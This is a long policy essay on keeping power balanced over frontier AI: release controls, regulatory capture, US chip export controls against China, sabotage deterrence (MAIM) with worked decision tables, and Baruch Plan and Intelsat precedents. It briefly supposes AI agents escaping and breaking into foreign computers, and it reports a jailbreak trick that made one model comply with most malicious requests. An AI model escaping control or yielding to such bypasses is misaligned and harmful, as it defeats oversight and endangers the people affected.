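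Competition among suppliers protects the government from an obstructive company, but it also weakens a company's refusal as a check on the government. Refusal still has value as a warning. Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of the Pentagon, but Congress and the public learned from it what the department wanted to be free to do. Losing the contract was a normal consequence of refusing, but a ban on doing business with any military contractor threatened every company that might refuse next.

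### Rules written with the companies they cover

Government control of releases also risks regulatory capture. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the voluntary framework came out of an August meeting between the White House and leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licensing system can become a barrier that protects established firms from newcomers.

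Part of this is hard to avoid, because the leading labs know the most about their models. A newcomer whose models are well below the threshold may also benefit if only the leaders have to wait for approval. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a small lab that isn't allowed to see the threshold can't tell how close it is or object to a rule that favours its larger competitors.

The government can also influence the companies. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, which could start with safety and eventually include control of what models may say. Companies might accept such demands in return for protection from competitors. Both sides would then gain at the public's expense, and neither would have much reason to expose the other.

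Aviation regulation is also subject to capture. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that this system had created conflicts of interest. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it relied on the labs' employees to run its tests. To avoid that, it would need to pay its own experts enough to keep them.

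### Keeping control from becoming a merger of powers

Published criteria make favouritism easier to see. Conner points out that under the present system an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but not its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. A government could publish the abilities that trigger a review, the names of the partners that get early access, and the reasons for each decision, though not its full hacking tests, since companies could train models to pass them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing of model parameters should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether parameters count as speech.

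Courts can enforce these limits, but slowly. An article in Just Security predicted that judges would immediately frustrate any mandatory licensing without a basis in statute. But the June withdrawal lasted only 19 days, and Anthropic waited 171 days for final judgment in California and 200 in Washington. At today's pace, models' time horizons nearly triple in 171 days. Courts can issue temporary orders sooner, but the Washington court refused one in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed the military's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

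A better law would let officials block a dangerous model at once, but require them to publish their reasons within days and lift the block unless a judge renewed it. A time limit alone would not be enough, because even a 30-day limit would have changed nothing in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the present system arbitrary but agrees that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases.

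A check also needs overseers who don't all answer to the same person. The June order involves the NSA, the Treasury, Homeland Security and several other offices, but the president can direct all of them. Conner proposes letting Congress override a restriction. Congress could also give an independent agency the power to test models and give only the executive the power to block them in an emergency. An official who wanted to favour one company would then need help from people with different superiors.

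The government's interest in having several suppliers may help keep power balanced. On June 5, Trump signed a national security memorandum on the use of AI. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, it tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly and to rely less on any one of them. That would make it harder for a company to coerce the government, or to plant a secret loyalty in its model, since competing models could help find it. Having several suppliers would also protect citizens if each supplier could refuse a use without losing its other customers. But if the government can ruin any company that refuses, several suppliers that all comply would restrain it no more than one would.

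## An American lead over China kept by chip export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy, aiming to stay ahead of China in AI rather than balance power with it. Supporters think democracies would use the lead responsibly and could give up part of it to work on safety. Critics fear that it would push China into a race or a war.

### How far ahead the United States is

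Amodei estimates that the American lead in model capability is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts it at 3 to 6 months, growing to 9 as new American restrictions take effect. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 6-month lead means the leader's models can do tasks about three times as long as the follower's can, and a 12-month lead about ten times as long.

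The gap in computing power looks much wider. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power in total as Huawei, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful.

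Electricity is a third measure of the American lead. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3. This ratio doesn't directly measure AI computing power, because the totals include data centres used for computing other than AI, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. China has plenty of power and buildings but lacks good chips, which the American controls restrict.

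Because labs add chips quickly, a country with far less compute can be only a short time behind. If China has a fifth of America's compute, as Segal estimated for May 2025, and both countries triple their compute every year, China would reach America's present level in about 18 months (ln 5 / ln 3 = 1.46 years), which is still longer than 6 to 12 months. Chinese labs make up some of the difference with skilled researchers, with American chips not counted in Huawei's output, and by copying American models.

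The American advantage is larger than the lead in months suggests, because a country with more chips can run more copies of its models. But it is smaller wherever China puts its models to better use. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that the United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

### How the controls work and how they leak

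The Commerce Department requires a licence to export to China AI chips above certain performance thresholds and many of the machines used to make them. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories, such as those in Taiwan, make with American technology. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government blocks the sale of those machines to China. Washington sometimes loosens the rules. It has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes.

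Export controls can also give a president power over American companies, as they apparently did when Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026.

Anthropic's May policy paper *2028* (2026) describes how Chinese labs get around the controls. Some use smuggled chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Others rent chips abroad, because American export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power at 1 million Nvidia H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

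Labs can also copy a model without the chips that trained it. They do this through distillation, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models. Chip controls limit this only indirectly, since distillation takes some computing power.

Parekh reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American labs moved to block smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation all at once. If they succeed, Chinese companies will depend more on Huawei, giving it more customers and China more reason to invest in it. Anthropic sees little evidence that this will close the gap. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with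 the labs the controls hold back, but Epoch's researchers also think Huawei is unlikely to catch up.

China uses export controls too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the United States was still pressing for normal shipments in September 2026. In October, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps, and the proposal exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal would barely affect America's current lead, because American labs don't rely on Chinese models. It would matter more if a Chinese lab made a breakthrough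 that Beijing wanted to keep in China.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic thinks that tighter chip export controls could secure an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It considers this the safest outcome because the best AI could let the Chinese government watch and punish its citizens using far fewer people. An army could also start using a new capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Mythos, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking abilities.

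The paper also argues that a close race makes labs in both countries less careful, and that Chinese labs are less careful already. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. The American government's AI testing centre found that, when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic thinks a larger American lead would ease the pressure to cut corners and give the United States more influence in safety talks with China.

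These are good reasons not to want the Chinese government to have the best AI, but weaker reasons to want a large American lead. China doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, so a 12-month lead might only delay a new method of repression by 12 months. A lead over China also does little to reduce competition among American labs. Even with DeepSeek a year behind, Anthropic can't slow down if OpenAI is only a month behind. American labs would have to slow down together, which would raise legal difficulties.

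Power is also unbalanced in the paper's good scenario, where the American lead is "commanding and expanding" and more compute produces better algorithms, which extend the lead further. If that continued, the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and other countries would have to trust its government not to abuse it. AI could replace reluctant soldiers and officials in a democracy too. Courts and elections are much better checks on a president than a foreign rival is, but a president with no serious rival abroad would have one less reason for restraint.

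### The case that a lead provokes a race or a war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the United States should not race to superintelligence. They warn that it could lose the race, provoke a war, or build an AI that nobody can control.

Their argument about war depends on what each country believes. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both countries might expect to win a war. One might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had hacked its systems. A government that feared that AI could locate its nuclear submarines might fire sooner in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. Bauschard makes the related point that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", which is an example of Powell's commitment problem.

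Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine. But they don't rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962. A clear sign that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would make an attack more likely.

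They see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence now. They trace the talk of a race mainly to Americans, many of them in the tech industry, and suggest that some probably believe it while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. If China isn't racing, an American drive for dominance could prompt it to start. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that aggressive American policy could cause a conflict and prevent a global agreement on AI safety. However, a government's public behaviour is weak evidence about its secret plans, and companies can race without government orders. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to take over his specialty but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would build the same models anyway.

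The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race to superintelligence but don't oppose all restrictions on chips. They treat the H200 sales as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently tried to race. Controls that kept China a few months behind while American labs slowed down would carry less risk of war than controls combined with an American race to superintelligence, but China would have to know which of the two it was facing.

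### What the leader would do, and how China could know

The United States could use a lead to study safety, bargain for a treaty, or overpower its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the country "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right, and then lead an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the American government would want to do so. A lead meant for safety could pass to leaders who want it for something else. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would serve human aims. In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht says Trump has indicated that he isn't interested in pacing AI development.

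A lead held for safety also looks much like a lead held for domination. Both require the same chips and data centres, and American labs keep their best methods secret. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing's hostile response. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering". In Zhang's translation, Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide advanced AI cheaply to everyone, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it.

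American leaders could show they wanted the lead for safety by slowing down and giving it up, since a government that wanted to dominate would be reluctant to lose months of progress. But that would also remove the protection the lead was supposed to provide. They could instead let inspectors confirm what American labs were doing, though Singer warns that the science of verification is at an early stage. The United States can't tell whether China would slow down after catching up, either. Singer thinks Beijing may become more willing to slow down as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

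The two governments have taken a small step towards talking about such dangers. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, both announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using the abbreviation of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".

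Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Amodei welcomed the incident channel. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But China would have to believe the explanation, and neither quoted statement commits either country to disclose what its models can do. The channel could prevent an accident from starting a war, but it would do little to ease China's fear of falling behind.

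### How much slowdown a lead can buy

Suppose the American lead is 9 months, and American labs slow to half their usual pace while Chinese labs continue at theirs. Each month, the Americans make half a month's progress and the Chinese make a full month's, so the lead shrinks by half a month and is gone after 18 months. More generally, if the leader works at a fraction r of its usual pace, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − r) months. The table shows how many months the follower needs to catch up.

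| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Leader halves its pace | Leader slows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 24 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay. In 18 months at half pace, American labs make 9 months of progress, so they end up 9 months behind where they would have been, just as if they had stopped completely for 9 months. Whatever the pace, the delay when China catches up equals the original lead. Bauschard reports that Amodei likewise reasons that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

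After an 18-month slowdown the two countries would be level, and any further slowdown by American labs alone would put China ahead. American labs would have to build a new lead before slowing down again. If Chinese labs progressed at three quarters of the American pace, the lead would grow by 3 months a year, so it would take three years to build a new 9-month lead. The United States would therefore want to save its slowdown until models were advanced enough for researchers to learn about the dangers from them, but not yet too dangerous to study.

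America would also need to know how large its lead was. If the lead could be anywhere from 3 to 12 months, a slowdown to half pace could last 6 to 24 months before China caught up. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also raises the question of how much China's progress depends on America's.

That dependence could make a lead last longer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. If the American pace fell to half and the Chinese pace fell to three quarters, a 9-month lead would last 36 months and allow 18 months of delay, twice as much as if China kept its full pace. The effect would fade as Chinese labs got closer and had less to copy. Stricter chip controls could slow China without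 relying on imitation, but they would allow the same delay only if they slowed China by as much.

Some safety measures require a smaller slowdown than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that specific safety demands would set the United States back by perhaps 1 to 2 percent in the race. If that means a pace 2 percent slower, a 9-month lead would last more than 37 years. So the need to beat China is a poor reason to oppose tests and safety reports, even if it is a serious argument against the United States stopping AI development alone.

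Researchers may need much more time to make advanced AI safe. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but today's lead would provide one year at best. The 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would provide one or two years, but taking that time would use up the whole lead. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than either lead would provide.

China would also have to slow down for a slowdown that long. It would have little reason to accept a freeze that left it 9 months behind, but it might accept a ceiling on capability that let its labs catch up first. The United States would still give up its lead, but it would get a Chinese commitment in return.

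## Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

A country that trails in AI could also try to protect itself by threatening to sabotage the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

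The proposal assumes that rivals would fear a superintelligence whether or not its makers could control it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that no promise of peaceful use would reassure a country such as Russia. This is Powell's commitment problem again, except that the declining state has options short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage even if no one recommends it, and they see MAIM as a way to make those threats less chaotic.

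The threats form an escalation ladder. Spying and covert interference with a model's training are near the bottom, followed by open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are at the top, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the proposal treats them as a last resort. A state that starts low on the ladder shows that it is serious and gives its rival time to stop.

To keep these threats from leading to war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. Governments would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would avoid defences so strong that rivals would see them as a bid for dominance. They would also develop ways to confirm where chips are and what a data centre is doing, so that nobody attacks one that only runs chatbots.

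### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, because enough of its weapons would survive in submarines and elsewhere. Striking first therefore gained nothing, and a government unsure whether an attack was coming could safely wait. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may be unable to respond, because a rival with superintelligence could block the sabotage. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD by making the first strike the basis of deterrence.

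*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's project and can sabotage it. The two sides must also agree on what would trigger a response and believe that restraint will benefit them. Nuclear deterrence meets all four conditions more easily.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
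|---|---|---|
| Seeing the danger | Satellites and radar detect a launch | Spies and analysts must infer progress from indirect signs |
| Being able to respond | Weapons survive a first strike | Sabotage may fail once the rival hardens or disperses its project |
| A clear trigger | A nuclear attack | Progress towards a capability that nobody can define precisely |
| A reward for restraint | A state that doesn't attack avoids destruction | A state that holds back may lose the race anyway |

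Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They argue that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack, since a leader who expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. They also want MAIM to last only some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

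Rewarding restraint may be the hardest condition to meet. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) points out that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Suppose both outcomes are worth 0 to the leader, success is worth 100, and the project has a 30 percent chance of surviving sabotage. Racing is then worth 30 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the leader races. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to bring further losses of more than about 43, or stopping would have to bring a benefit of more than 30, for instance because the rival stops too.

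Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a leader that races anyway. The leader would have to divert money from research to defence, and might choose slower, less alarming methods to avoid an attack. But MAIM ends the race only if the leader gives in. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford writes that one step in the argument is for the United States, as the leader, to decide that negotiating a mutual slowdown is better than risking war with China.

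### Progress is hard to see

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI programme to watch. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals, senior American officials said they were surprised. Governments could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might think it was rushing to build superintelligence.

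American intelligence agencies would have to watch many labs and sites, and China would have good reason to hide or misrepresent its progress. Spies would have less access than METR's staff had at Anthropic. Spies who did learn enough to judge a rival's progress could probably also help their own country copy it, so the rival could mistake monitoring for theft.

It is also unclear how much progress should trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI conducts AI research fully autonomously. But AI's share of the research could grow gradually until people were no longer needed. One critic, David Abecassis, warns that the final stage might last only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would last months or years under most projections, and that a threat can work without a precise line. For example,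 American generals have indicated that the United States could respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. However, a lab could automate the last of its research in secret, so rivals might miss it, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* questions whether any fixed threshold for sabotage makes sense. If China's AI stayed nearly as good as America's, China would probably remain a great power even after both had superintelligence. The danger comes from a widening capability gap, so each government would need to know how its rival's best unreleased models compared with its own.

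Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government that has publicly promised to attack under certain conditions risks its credibility if it waits for better evidence.

### Defences remove the milder threats first

Critics and supporters disagree about whether either country could carry out its threats. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's labs easy targets because most have lax security, they depend on fragile supply chains for chips, and their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

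Both may be right, because damaging a project is easier than ending it. Suppose a project has ten equal sites, and an attack on each has an independent 90 percent chance of success. On average, the attacker would destroy nine tenths of the project's computing power, but would have only a 35 percent chance of disabling all ten sites. Sabotage would probably delay the project, and the victim could use that time to rebuild with better defences.

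Labs already have reasons to improve their security against thieves and their own escaped AI agents. But defences against hackers also block covert sabotage by foreign governments. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, and that would be dangerously unstable. Leaving labs vulnerable would preserve the milder threats but also make their models easier to steal.

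### Retaliation and escalation

In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller explains why the threat of equal retaliation may not protect the leader. A country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice some of its own AI industry to damage a stronger one, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse, which increases the risk of war. The threat of retaliation is an even weaker deterrent against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous, although attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage.

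Fear of an attack could cause one. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack if it appears close to success, so each has a reason to strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### When to wait and when to strike

In an example with invented numbers, a trailing state believes with probability p that its rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage. It rates being dominated as a loss of 100 and a major war as an additional loss of 200.

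If the state waits, its expected loss is 100p. Covert sabotage has a 40 percent chance of stopping the rival and a 4 percent chance of causing a war, so the expected loss is 8 + 60p. A missile strike has a 90 percent chance of stopping the rival but a 20 percent chance of causing a war, for an expected loss of 40 + 10p.

| Confidence that the rival is close | Wait | Covert sabotage | Missile strike | Best choice |
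|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 41 | Wait |
| 30% | 30 | 26 | 43 | Sabotage |
| 50% | 50 | 38 | 45 | Sabotage |
| 70% | 70 | 50 | 47 | Missiles |
| 90% | 90 | 62 | 49 | Missiles |

The state should wait if its confidence is below 20 percent, use covert sabotage between 20 and 64 percent, and launch missiles above that. More generally, attacking is better than waiting when the state's confidence, p, is greater than C/(sD), where C is the expected loss from war, s is the chance that the attack works, and D is the loss from being dominated. A state can therefore have good reason to attack a rival it thinks is probably harmless. If it attacks at 30 percent confidence and that estimate is accurate, there is a 70 percent chance that the rival was harmless.

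Now suppose the rival improves its defences against hackers, so that covert sabotage works only 5 percent of the time. Sabotage is then never worth the risk of war. Better cybersecurity alone makes a missile strike more likely, because the state now launches missiles at 44 percent confidence instead of 64 percent.

Better information helps only if it arrives in time. Suppose the state is 50 percent confident that its rival is close to finishing, and an inspection could settle the question in a month. If nothing changed during that month, waiting and striking only if the rival proved to be close would give an expected loss of 25, compared with 38 from covert sabotage now. But a rival that is close has some chance x of finishing within the month, which raises the expected loss from waiting to 25 + 25x. The state should wait if x is below 52 percent and otherwise act immediately. A nuclear power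 deciding whether to retaliate has no such deadline, because its submarines will still be able to strike a month later.

The state's fear of domination matters as much as its evidence. If it rated domination as a loss of 50 instead of 100, it would wait until it was 40 percent confident that its rival was close before acting. Even if it were certain, it would never prefer missiles to covert sabotage.

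### Would AI overcome nuclear weapons?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that superintelligence would be unlikely to make a nuclear power defenceless, which gives trailing states a reason to be less afraid. An attacker would need a great many things to go right the first time to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and could not test the attack realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, choose its actions at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. A country that could still destroy some of an invader's cities would be dangerous to attack, however good the invader's drones were.

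If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country that falls behind has much less need to sabotage the leader. The leader's own nuclear weapons would also protect its data centres from missiles, so the most extreme threat in MAIM, a missile strike on those data centres, would be hard to believe. The threat would become more credible if governments expected nuclear deterrence to fail, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a superintelligence might cause that. As Mueller points out, deterrence depends on what political leaders believe, even if they are wrong.

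Some evidence suggests that leaders would hold back from sabotage. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for roughly four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to prolong it. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. China might also prefer to copy American labs' discoveries, in which case sabotaging those labs would be counterproductive.

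### New proposals in 2026

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026) used game theory to model competition between the United States and China. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but the basic model was a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries ended up sabotaging each other. MAIM's supporters hope instead that the threat of sabotage will make most of it unnecessary. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes made the competition less stable. Repeated rounds often make cooperation easier because players can punish a betrayal later, but this helps little if one round could produce a permanent winner. The model left room for cooperation when it included dangers both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

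Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, went further in *Superpowers and AGI*, an August report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Stokes wanted the US government to study whether it could use diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes also called for preparatory drills. The Chinese news site Guancha said the proposal pushed technological competition towards a shooting war. The threat Stokes considers would apply only if China were about to win, so it would protect an American advantage, whereas MAIM is meant to restrain whoever leads.

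RAND researchers have proposed making AI programmes harder to attack instead of relying on the threat of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

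In the example above, resilience helps if it protects against missiles as well as hackers. If a missile strike had a 45 percent chance of success instead of 90 percent, and covert sabotage no longer worked, the state would not strike until it was 89 percent confident. But strong defences would also protect a leader that was pulling away. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with no sudden moment when one country could take over. If he is wrong, resilience could help the leader gain the decisive advantage that its rivals fear.

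### How much of a balance MAIM can keep

MAIM could help keep the United States and China roughly balanced if AI improves gradually and both can still use mild forms of sabotage. It is least reliable when progress is fast, because governments then have less time to check their evidence and more to lose by waiting. A country in the lead could also use sabotage to keep its rivals behind. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage, and its AI would probably make it better at hacking.

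The balance would also exclude most of the world, since few countries could seriously damage an American or Chinese project. Within those two countries, MAIM could make power less balanced. A government that expected attacks on its labs would have reason to guard them, keep their work secret and perhaps merge them into a national project. Foreign sabotage might slow such a project, but it would not give citizens, courts or legislators any control over it.

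MAIM is therefore more convincing as an account of how a race to superintelligence could lead to war than as a plan for keeping power balanced. Threats would be less dangerous if they enforced rules that states had already accepted. In the same RAND collection, Miles Brundage would reserve the threat of force for extreme cases in which a state violates well-defined safety and security standards and endangers other countries. The state would know in advance what it must not do, and a coalition would handle the response. But governments would first have to agree on the standards and how to verify compliance.

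## Shared international projects and verified limits

Governments that wanted to stop competing at the frontier could build the most advanced AI together or limit what each of them builds. They have tried both before, with atomic energy and communications satellites.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect all other atomic work. Once this system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

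The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its research while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would still have known how to build them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Stalin also had a weapons programme under way and expected the authority to have a pro-American majority. Under a freeze on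 AI development, China would likewise have to accept inspectors while it was behind.

### Intelsat and its votes

Intelsat, the organization that built the first global system of communications satellites, was more successful. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s the United States could have built the system alone, but it chose to share it to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their expected use and received votes in the same proportion. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system, which reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

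The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original shares:

| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 |
| Twelve other European members together | 9.9 |

If members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could win those votes alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States, but it also needed allies. Britain and France together were enough, with 14.5 votes, while France and West Germany fell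 just short, with 12.2. If all the Europeans refused, the remaining members had only 8.5 votes, so the proposal failed.

For some decisions about the first satellites, that European veto lasted only 60 days. If there was still no agreement, the United States then needed only 8.5 votes from other members, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan had together. Britain's 8.4 votes alone weren't enough. The Europeans also couldn't stop a meeting by staying away, because the quorum was the largest member's votes plus 8.5.

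New members diluted the existing members' shares, but the agreement limited newcomers to 17 percent in total, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). But Europe lost its collective veto once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, because those newcomers could then join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 votes.

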